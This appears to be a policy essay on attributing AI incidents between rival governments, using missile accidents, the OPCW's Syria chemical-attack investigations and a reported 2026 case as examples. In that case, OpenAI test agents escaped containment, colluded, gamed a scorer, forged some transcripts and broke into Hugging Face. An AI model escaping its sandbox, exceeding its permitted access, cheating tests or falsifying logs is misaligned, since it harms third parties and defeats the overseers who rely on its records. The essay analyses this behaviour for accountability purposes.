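odds of an attack after the warning = odds before × (chance that an attacker would warn ÷ chance that an innocent government would warn)

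These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often governments warn after AI accidents. Suppose Chinese officials initially think it 60 per cent likely that Washington ordered the attack, which is odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that governments send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning is then a quarter as likely after an attack as after an accident, so receiving one cuts the odds to 3 to 8, a probability of about 27 per cent.

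| What Beijing receives | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Revised estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 80% | 20% | 27% |
| No warning | 20% | 80% | 86% |
| A warning, if attackers warn as often as the innocent | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Evidence that an attacker could rarely supply | 80% | 5% | 9% |

A useful warning is persuasive because an attacker who sent one would help end its own operation. But attackers may adapt. If a vague message about a "technical problem" were enough to calm Beijing, every attacker would send one, and the estimate would stay at 60 per cent, as in the third row.

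Better evidence would come from records that existed before the attack or that somebody else holds. The hosting firm in Singapore could confirm when the company rented the servers and what the agents did on them. A test plan that the company had sealed beforehand would also help.

Silence is harder to interpret. In the table it counts as strong evidence of guilt, but it is only if an innocent government would have known about the accident by then. At hour 8, Washington knows nothing, so it could not have sent a warning whether or not the attack was an accident. Its silence should therefore leave Beijing's estimate roughly unchanged. If American companies have 15 days to report, two weeks of silence may also be innocent.

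Poor reporting at home also makes a government's warnings less convincing. Suppose that Washington warned after only 30 per cent of accidents, because companies often kept quiet, while attackers still warned 20 per cent of the time. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only to 50 per cent, and silence would raise it only to 63. A strict reporting law would make an American warning more believable, but it would also make American silence more suspicious, so Washington would have to be sure its companies obeyed the law.

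### An Indian missile and a Norwegian rocket

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it for about seven minutes until it came down near Mian Channu. The two countries' military operations chiefs have a hotline, but India did not warn Pakistan promptly. Pakistan's military described the incident publicly the next day, and on 11 March India admitted firing the missile, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

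By then the admission was less likely to change minds. India was responding to facts that Pakistan had already published, and a government that had fired the missile on purpose might have said much the same. Pakistan asked why India had not informed it at once and whether India's armed forces or "rogue elements" had handled the missile. It also asked for a joint inquiry. India refused and held its own, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan rejected the findings and repeated its request. India's shift from blaming a technical malfunction to blaming human error cannot have helped, even though first explanations are often incomplete.

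Pakistan did not retaliate, but India's admission may have had little to do with that. Pakistani officers could see on the first evening that a single unarmed missile had hit nothing important and that no others had followed, which did not look much like a deliberate attack. After an AI accident, the physical evidence would be less reassuring, because the agents might keep doing damage and their activity would look much like the work of a competent team of hackers.

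India and Pakistan had signed an agreement in 2007 that, much like the 1971 agreement, requires immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons. It did not cover a missile without a nuclear warhead. Pakistan could not have been sure what the missile carried while it was in the air, so a duty to notify based on what the victim could see would have been more useful.

The Norwegian case went wrong in a different way. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Weeks earlier, Norway had given Russia and other countries a range of dates for the launch, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They saw a large rocket climbing from the Norwegian Sea region on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose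 nuclear briefcase was activated. Within minutes, officers could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to responding, and some think later accounts exaggerated the danger. Either way, Norway's warning never reached the radar crews who needed it. An American message about the Shanghai agents could fail in the same way if it reached China's foreign ministry but not the bank's engineers or the officials briefing the leadership.

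### Reasons to stay silent

A company that reports an accident creates evidence that can be used against it in court. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one expert, Thierer, who says reporting could expose companies to litigation. Another, Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, thinks a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because a company that had learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Both may be right at different times. Reports help a company show years of careful practice, but on the first night after an accident its lawyers will be thinking about that accident. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

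The law could reduce this fear by barring courts from using a promptly filed report as proof of fault, while still letting victims sue over the accident. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. Governments similarly worry about being liable to other states, but they also run a legal risk if they know about the agents and stay silent.

Secrecy is a better reason for caution. India may have refused a joint inquiry partly because it would have had to let Pakistani investigators look closely at one of its main missile systems. A warning about AI agents could similarly reveal how well a new model can hack. The nuclear convention lets a government send information in confidence, which limits how the recipient can use it. Rivals could not trust each other to respect that limit, but they could leave out the sensitive details, so secrecy rarely justifies sending no warning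 at all.

Embarrassment may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, since the official who would send the warning may work for the government that failed to supervise the company. Whether silence is the better choice depends mostly on the chance of discovery. Suppose a government would lose one unit of reputation by admitting an accident, but ten if the victim discovered it independently. Silence then makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. At hour 14, American officials might guess that it was, not knowing that Chinese responders had traced the account eight hours earlier.

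## Investigating and naming the culprit: the chemical weapons team

If Washington stayed silent, or Beijing did not believe its warning, somebody would have to establish afterwards who had attacked the bank. The best-developed international precedent is the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The team has published five reports on chemical attacks in Syria since 2020. It blamed the Syrian air force in four of them and Islamic State in the other.

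### Why the OPCW set up the team

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission has investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria since 2014, but it is only allowed to determine whether chemical weapons were used, not who used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint OPCW–UN mechanism to identify those responsible. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, vetoed the mechanism's renewal in October and November 2017, and it closed.

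Reports of chemical attacks increased in early 2018. Analysts who advised the IIT saw a possible connection with the end of the joint mechanism, according to the OPCW's report on Douma (2023). But the Syrian army was also beginning a major offensive in eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, so attacks might have increased anyway.

Governments that still wanted the culprits named turned to the OPCW's member states, because no country has a veto there. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's own staff, more than the two-thirds majority required. Russia and Syria opposed the new team, according to Middle East Online's *OPCW says Syrian forces perpetrated 2017 chemical attack*. The team started work in June 2019. It takes only cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that a chemical attack happened or probably happened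 and the joint mechanism did not reach a conclusion.

### How the team investigates

The team chooses incidents by how severe they were, how much reliable information already exists and which chemical the attackers used. It also considers whether an attack fits a pattern and how credible the witnesses are. These criteria favour cases that investigators have a good chance of solving, so the five reports are not a representative sample of chemical attacks in Syria.

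The investigators cannot force anyone to give them evidence. They start with the Fact-Finding Mission's files, then ask governments, aid groups, witnesses and research institutes for more. For Douma, they reviewed over 19,000 files and 66 witness statements, and considered data from 70 samples. They do not contact potential witnesses if an interview might endanger them.

Each sample needs a chain of custody, a record of who held it at every moment, so that nobody can swap or alter it unnoticed. Laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests do most of the analysis. One sample from Douma, a piece of copper wire, had been in the OPCW's own laboratory since May 2018, so the team could have it tested years later. Specialists check the hidden data in video and photo files and compare the buildings shown with maps and satellite images.

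To limit bias, the team hires outside experts who have not worked on the incident before. The toxicologist in the Douma case received anonymised accounts from 55 people. Two of the munitions specialists worked together and a third worked separately, so the team could compare their conclusions.

Before reaching a conclusion, the investigators list the ways the incident could have happened, including those the accused government has suggested. In the OPCW's report on Kafr Zeita (2026), for example, one scenario was that somebody had taken a cylinder from an earlier strike and placed it at the scene to incriminate the government. For each scenario, the investigators also consider whether commanders ordered the operation or a rogue unit acted alone.

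### What "reasonable grounds" means

The team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person, group or government was involved, meaning that enough reliable information supports the conclusion. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard, which does not correspond to a specific probability.

Judges at the International Criminal Court need reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. An IIT finding is therefore formally closer to the case for an arrest than to a guilty verdict, though the evidence in a given report may be much stronger than the standard requires.

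A trial also lets the accused contest the evidence in ways that the IIT does not. A defence lawyer could question the toxicologist, but the Douma report does not name the toxicologist. The team did invite Syria to submit information about Douma and to meet at a place of Syria's choosing, but Syria had not replied when the report came out more than a year later.

The investigators establish facts and leave legal conclusions to others. They might find, for example, that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder, but the OPCW's member states decide whether Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, and courts decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime. The team passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors.

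Evidence about who gave the orders tends to be less direct than evidence about who carried them out. When the team published its first report, its coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that attacks "of such a strategic nature" could have happened only on orders from senior commanders, according to The Times of Israel. That is a reasonable inference about a regular air force, but weaker evidence than a written order. The published reports on Douma and Kafr Zeita name the Tiger Forces as the unit in control of the helicopters, but many individual names are blacked out.

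### Douma: testing the claim of a staged attack

Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta in April 2018. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April, and on the evening of 7 April, during a heavy bombardment, medical staff reported dozens of casualties from a chemical attack. The next morning, the rebels agreed to surrender. On 14 April, the United States, Britain and France, which had blamed the Syrian government for the attack, bombed government sites in response. OPCW inspectors did not reach the building where most of the victims had died until a week later, on 21 April.

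Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, had staged the attack with Western support. In different versions of the claim, people had pretended to be ill, brought in bodies from elsewhere, put gas cylinders into existing shell craters, or poured bleach around the rooms to imitate traces of chlorine.

The Fact-Finding Mission gave its first results in July 2018. It had tested 29 of its 129 samples and found possible chlorine but no nerve agent, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). Its inspectors also visited two sites where Syria suspected that rebels had made chemical weapons, and found no sign of it. In March 2019 the mission concluded that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. It said it was "possible" that the gas came from two yellow industrial cylinders,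 one on the roof of a residential building and the other on a bed in a building nearby. The IIT still had to establish whether the gas had come from these cylinders and how they had got there.

Chlorine gas and bleach can both add chlorine atoms to phenols, a family of compounds found in many materials. Bleach can add up to three, but the team's chemist found no scientific record of it adding a fourth to make tetrachlorophenol. That step requires highly reactive chlorine gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room below the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint from the bedroom where the other cylinder lay. Tetrachlorophenol also occurs as an impurity in certain wood preservatives, but the samples did not contain the main ingredient of those preservatives.

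The traces were strongest near the rooftop cylinder and weakest in the street. To fake this pattern, a hoaxer would have had to apply bleach of different strengths in different places. Inspectors also found two chlorinated compounds together in conifer wood from a water-tank support and from the bed. Before the Douma investigation, scientists did not generally know that chlorine gas leaves this pair in conifer wood, so a hoaxer would have had to imitate an unpublished chemical signature on pieces of wood that inspectors might never have tested.

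The chemistry is strong evidence against the bleach story, but somebody on the ground could still have opened a real chlorine cylinder. To rule that out, the team had to show that the cylinders had fallen from the sky.

**How far the cylinders fell.** The cylinder on the bed had apparently come through a reinforced concrete roof, leaving a hole 166 centimetres long. Experts calculated that it must have hit the roof at 50 to 60 metres a second. Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared.

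The only taller building nearby would have allowed a drop of at most 16 metres, which gives a speed of about 18 metres a second. When engineers dropped a replica cylinder from that height, it did not break through a replica of the roof. By the same calculation, an impact at 50 to 60 metres a second requires a fall of about 130 to 180 metres. The team's simulations, which included air resistance and the aircraft's forward speed, gave 140 to 250 metres.

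The cylinders had landed in different positions, one nose-down and the other almost flat. In the simulations, this could happen even if both fell from the same height at the same speed. Changing the initial tilt from 101 to 105 degrees turned a flat landing into a nose-down one.

The cylinders were in metal frames with fixed fins, which would not have fitted in the barrels of the large improvised mortars that the rebels in Douma had, though some of those mortars were powerful enough to fire an object of this weight. Each frame also had wheels that would help a crew roll it out of an aircraft. The team had found similar frames after earlier chlorine attacks. Carrying the cylinders upstairs by hand would have meant moving nearly 300 kilograms through narrow passages in two buildings during heavy shelling, without anyone noticing.

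The team used witness accounts and flight records to work out whose aircraft carried out the attack. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight records show no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04. Five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters then left Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and observers saw five circling over the town between 19:10 and 19:38. The flight takes roughly 8 to 15 minutes, so the departure times match the sightings. Only Syrian and Russian forces controlled the airspace. Russian troops were also at Dumayr, but the team had information from several sources that these helicopters belonged to a Syrian brigade and were under Tiger Forces command. The published discussion of the flights does not identify who recorded them, so outsiders cannot easily check this part of the case.

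In two computer models of how the gas spread, it reached lethal levels on every floor below the rooftop cylinder within three minutes, blocking the staircase. This fits where people died. Several had gone upstairs, as the usual advice for chemical attacks recommended, and so moved towards the source of the gas. The investigators saw no injuries in the videos to suggest that bombs had killed these people elsewhere.

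The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that gas from the one on the roof had killed 43 people it could name. It could not determine whether a second helicopter was involved, or whether the rooftop cylinder had hit a wall before it landed. These gaps affect the details of the flight more than the finding of who was responsible.

### Disputes over the Douma evidence

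Prensa Latina reported that Syria's foreign ministry dismissed the Douma findings as unscientific and accused the team of ignoring experts and former OPCW inspectors. The accusation was unfair, because the team had examined the best-known dissenting analysis in detail.

That analysis, an "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, then an OPCW inspector, leaked in 2019. It concluded that both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Henderson assumed that an aircraft would have dropped them from at least 500 metres. He calculated that from that height the rooftop cylinder should have gone right through the floor, but it had stuck in the hole. The IIT's experts replied that the assessment gave no reason for the 500-metre minimum, so its results could show only that the cylinder had fallen from lower down.

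Henderson also thought that the cylinder on the bed could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The team's experts agreed that the cylinder and its frame had originally been slightly too long, at 167.5 centimetres against 166. But the impact had bent the fins and torn off part of the frame, which reduced the length to about 150 centimetres.

The experts had less to say about how the cylinder crossed the room to the bed. The hole is not above the bed, so the cylinder must have bounced off the floor and turned around. They considered this plausible, citing damage to the wardrobe and shower. This is the least satisfying part of the reconstruction, but someone trying to stage a convincing scene would probably have put the cylinder directly below the hole.

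Other critics focus on the victims' symptoms. *‘Highly Protected’*, an article on Transcend Media Service, says that German toxicologists consulted by the OPCW thought the foam on the victims' faces was inconsistent with chlorine, and that the IIT failed to address this. That is only partly right. The Douma report attributes the foam to chlorine reacting with moisture in the body, and the team's toxicologist found the accounts of victims and medical staff consistent with a large, rapid release. But the report's section on symptoms does not mention the Germans' opinion or explain why the team's expert disagreed with it.

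An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, but it did not settle whether their criticisms were right. The IIT did not address the engineering until its technical reply three years later. The OPCW would probably have harmed itself less by publishing the dissenting calculations in 2019 with a response.

### Working without access to the scene

Syria did not let the IIT visit Douma, so the team relied on samples and measurements that the Fact-Finding Mission had taken 14 to 18 days after the attack, when Russian military police were guarding the buildings. By then somebody had turned the rooftop cylinder over and removed most of its frame. Later investigators could not examine either cylinder. Syria had earlier said they were in a "secure location", but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed both.

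The team considered the movement of objects immaterial to its findings. This seems right for the chemical traces, because the government and Russian forces who took control of the town from 8 April had no reason to add evidence of chlorine. But rebels still controlled the buildings on the first night, so possible tampering in those hours deserves more attention.

The tetrachlorophenol from the first building is also weaker evidence than the rest. A third party collected the piece of concrete it came from on 8 April, and the concrete did not reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until 24 July. The team reconstructed who had held it in between, but a sceptic could reasonably give it less weight. The samples from the second building do not have this problem, because OPCW inspectors collected them.

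Syria's new government opened the country to the team after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. According to an OPCW progress report (2026), the delegation that met the new president in Damascus in February 2025 included the first IIT member to enter Syria. While investigating the attack on Kafr Zeita, team members made two more trips, and in September 2025 officials gave them documents about it. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

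Even then, the investigators did not go to Kafr Zeita, because of security and logistical problems and because they expected to find little that would help after nine years. Access is therefore most valuable in the first weeks, when a government that has something to hide is least likely to grant it. The documents came from people who had just overthrown the accused government and had reasons to want it blamed. They are still worth considering, but investigators should check them as carefully as they would have checked documents from Assad's officials.

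### Whether the team exceeds the Convention

Russia's main objection is that the OPCW's 2018 decision to create the team was *ultra vires*, or beyond the organisation's authority. When the OPCW asked Russia for information about Douma in January 2022, Russia replied that the duty to cooperate under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not apply to work done under that decision, and it supplied no further evidence.

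The members who voted for the decision relied on a clause that makes their conference responsible for overseeing the Convention and reviewing compliance with it. It is hard to review compliance without knowing who used the weapons. The team also leaves any final ruling that a state has broken the Convention to the member states. These are good answers to the legal objection, but they did not persuade Russia to hand over anything. Negotiators of a new treaty could avoid much of this dispute by writing the power to name culprits into the text, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

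Critics have also accused the team of working for the West. Its fourth report counts against this, because the team blamed Islamic State, an enemy of the Syrian government, for a 2015 chemical attack in Marea, Syria. The team reasoned that only Islamic State had the means, motive and capability to use sulfur mustard in that attack, according to Modern Diplomacy's *OPCW identifies ISIL as perpetrators of 2015 chemical attack in Marea, Syria* (2024).

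### Five reports and their delays

The first report covered three attacks that hit the town of Ltamenah within a week. In one, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital (al-bab, *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria*, 2020). The table shows the delay between each attack and the report on it.

| Place | Date of attack | Finding | Date of report | Delay |
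|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force used sarin twice and chlorine once | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force used chlorine | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force used chlorine | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Islamic State used sulfur mustard | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
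| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force used chlorine | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The investigations were much shorter than these delays. The IIT published its first report ten months after starting work and spent about two years on Douma. Most of the remaining delay came from earlier steps. The IIT did not exist until 2019, and it could not take up Kafr Zeita until the Fact-Finding Mission had finished its own report in January 2022. The IIT then waited another two years before starting.

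Delay also weakened the evidence. After eight years, witnesses to the Kafr Zeita attack had trouble remembering details or finding documents. A standing team with authority to investigate and name culprits from the first day could avoid years of waiting, but ten months would still be too slow for officials who must decide how to respond within days.

### What followed from the findings

The first report had the clearest consequences. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council told Syria to declare the weapons and facilities it had left out of earlier declarations. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran were among the 15. China's vote suggests that Beijing might be wary of any similar body for AI incidents.

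Syria lost its vote in the OPCW's conference and Executive Council, and could no longer stand for election to the council or hold office in the organisation. According to Newsday, it was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member. The sanction had little practical effect, because Syria had few votes to lose and kept its main ally. The reports also went to the UN Security Council, where Russia could veto any punishment, and the Security Council imposed none.

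Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog* reports that Human Rights Watch wanted prosecutors to use the findings against the individuals responsible. Prosecutors still could, because the team organises its evidence for later use in court. It is harder to say whether the reports deterred anyone. Each came out at least three years after the attacks it describes, and the war had changed a good deal by the time the first report appeared.

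The suspension lasted until after Assad's fall. A November 2025 OPCW decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, considered Syria's return, and the Executive Council restored its rights on 9 July 2026. The council adopted its decision by consensus, with 67 countries as sponsors (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The OPCW cited a "change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

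In May 2026, with help from Syria's new authorities, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported. By September Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). These finds confirm that Assad's government had not declared all its chemical weapons, but do not show who carried out any particular attack.

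Syria has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the former government's chemical weapons programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). If a flight log or loading order from Dumayr airbase for 7 April 2018 has survived, investigators could use it to check whether the team, which never saw the buildings, reached the right answer about Douma.

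## Investigating an AI incident jointly

The OPCW could keep samples from Douma in its own laboratory, but after an AI incident much of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and the AI agents involved may have altered it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard such a case can be to solve, even when the victim and the developer are both trying.

### How two companies solved the Hugging Face case

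According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had early signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can hack, and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. Staff took the store offline, tightened the rules and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

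Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went to the police. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had records of more than 17,000 events and knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model without safeguards. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The company was right, but an attack by a capable criminal with a good model might have looked much the same.

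On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did not yet know that the intruder was its own test.

Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's network led its staff to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

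Fox Business, relaying a Reuters report, says the companies first made contact on 20 July. That fits OpenAI's account if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about who was responsible. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

On either account, the match came a week after the attack ended, and partly by luck. A later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that started its search. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have started looking much later.

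### What METR was allowed to check

OpenAI then invited outside investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to its offices for a total of six days in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

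They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had been trying to cheat on test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. As with the Indian missile, the first official explanation needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) had initially said that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR's team found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

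The most useful finding for a case of mistaken blame is that all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task, which told them to use only one specified weakness in the target software. The investigators therefore had a good explanation of the attack that did not involve anyone ordering it. But the transcripts came from OpenAI, which vouched that nobody had redacted them. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare with the transcripts.

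The agents had also falsified some of the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained misleading commands or results. All the cases the team found were small, obvious trials, apparently meant to help fool the scorer rather than human investigators. The team thought large-scale forgery was unlikely because it would have expected to see intermediate attempts, but it could not rule out forgeries too subtle to notice.

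There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. Wijk and colleagues accept that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. A foreign government would probably object to a suspect's model helping to review the evidence.

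The terms also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that other researchers had found OpenAI agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes some activity there in May, but the period METR examined began a month later. A company that sets the dates of an investigation can leave out the start of a pattern without withholding any records from the period under review.

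OpenAI widened access when the investigators asked. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The team learned only then that a word it had taken for a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, its published account would have been less accurate.

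### If the victim had been a foreign ministry

Hugging Face published its account three days after the attack ended. If the agents had broken into the Chinese finance ministry instead, the ministry might have told nobody, and OpenAI would have had no public report of an intrusion to compare with its files. If OpenAI's staff had found the ministry's passwords anyway, they would probably have called lawyers and the US government before calling Beijing. To confirm the match, Chinese officials would have had to tell an American company with Pentagon ties which passwords the intruder had stolen.

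They would also have interpreted the same clues differently. Hugging Face took the agent's sophistication as a sign of an AI laboratory, whereas a ministry's analysts might well have suspected an intelligence agency. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent sent every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result. The employee concluded that the agent was not trying to break things, but a ministry might have taken this as evidence of a careful spy.

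The agents had launched the attack through a computer that an innocent third party was renting from Modal, a cloud company. If that customer had been a defence contractor, investigators could have traced the attack to it and looked no further.

After working with OpenAI for 24 hours, Delangue said he strongly believed the company had no malicious intent. A rival government would be unlikely to reach that conclusion so quickly, or to accept a report if the accused company had invited the investigators and could edit the text.

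### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence from an AI incident may concern origin (whose system acted), control (who, if anyone, was directing the system) or intent (whether anyone meant to cause the harm). Origin is usually the easiest to establish.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How someone could forge or withhold it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Victim, hosting firm and developer each hold a part | Agents or staff alter entries, or a holder leaves some out | Origin; control too, if the logs include the agents' instructions |
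| Account and cloud records | Cloud, hosting and payment firms | An attacker uses a stolen account, or a firm refuses a foreign request | Origin |
| Model weights | The developer, or anybody with a copy | The developer supplies a different version or deletes the right one | Which model could have acted this way |
| Agent identifiers | The agents' operator, or whoever issues them | An agent invents or copies a name | Origin, if the identifier carries a digital signature |
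| Training records | The developer | The developer omits some training runs | Whether training encouraged the behaviour; some evidence of intent |

**Activity logs.** A log is most convincing when investigators can check it against a separate record. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruding agent's actions from logs it had left on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators could compare these logs with OpenAI's transcripts, so a forger would have had to change both consistently to mislead them.

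Developers could make later tampering easier to detect by sending an outside body a hash of each hour's logs, as with the sealed test plans. But a hash cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If an agent disguised a command before the system logged it, the logs would still match the hash despite the false entry.

**Account and cloud records** made it possible to solve the Hugging Face case, because the same storage account turned up in both companies' investigations. They are less reliable for identifying a person. The agents had used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, so some account names belonged to people who weren't involved. In the Shanghai case, the account does belong to the developer, but the billing records cannot show whether an employee or an agent rented the servers in Singapore.

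**Model weights.** Investigators with access to the weights could repeat the test on a closed network and see whether the agents tried to escape again. If they did so without encouragement, an accident would become more plausible. If they didn't, that would be only weak evidence against one. If agents escaped in one run in 1,000, a hundred repeats would miss the behaviour about nine times in ten. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its test, so it had many more chances to see a rare escape.

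The company would have to prove that these were the same weights, for instance with a hash recorded before the accident. Even this would not establish who was running them, because a thief's copy is identical to the developer's. Weights are too valuable to hand to a rival, so any repeat would have to happen on the developer's premises.

**Agent identifiers.** The agents in the OpenAI incident gave themselves names, and some impersonated others. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) notes that some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents left about 17,000 edits on a German-language wiki under more than 3,700 names, and nobody could tell from the names how many agents there had been. A developer's signature on the agents' traffic would be better evidence of its origin, though an intruder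 who stole the signing key could produce it too.

**Training records** can help explain why agents misbehaved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that, in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that the system had sometimes rewarded them for it. This supports the view that the break-in was an accident. Records of training against copies of a particular Chinese bank's software would suggest that a break-in at that bank was deliberate. General training in hacking would suggest neither, since companies use it for defensive research and governments could use it for attacks.

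In the Shanghai case, Beijing would also want to know whether an American agency had asked the company to attack the bank. These technical records would not settle that, because such a request would more probably be made in a contract, a message or a meeting. Investigators would need to see who had approved and paid for the test. They could not prove that no secret order existed, but a sealed test plan that matched what the agents did would be strong evidence against one.

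### Why no cyber-attribution body has authority over states

Researchers and companies have proposed shared investigations of cyberattacks for more than a decade. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) describes the main plans. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states that would investigate attacks, attribute them and recommend ways to calm a dispute. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a public-private organisation of technical experts that would review accusations by governments or companies and publish its own findings only in certain cases.

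*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND report that Microsoft commissioned, proposed a consortium of private experts with no government members. It would investigate at a victim's request and publish its conclusions, but leave punishment to others. The report insisted on "broad membership across geopolitical lines" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2017) so that readers would be less likely to suspect political influence.

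None of these became an official body, but Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up the CyberPeace Institute in 2019. It studies attacks and publishes information that can help others attribute them. It cannot force a government to hand over evidence.

Shany and Schmitt asked officials, lawyers and technical experts why the plans had stalled. Powerful states saw little need for an outside body, because they had their own intelligence agencies and allies. Some also preferred to keep the law vague so that they had more freedom to act. The individual plans had weaknesses too. States might have politicised the Atlantic Council's version, and some people doubted Microsoft's motives. RAND's consortium gave governments little influence over its work, and private security firms already offered similar investigations.

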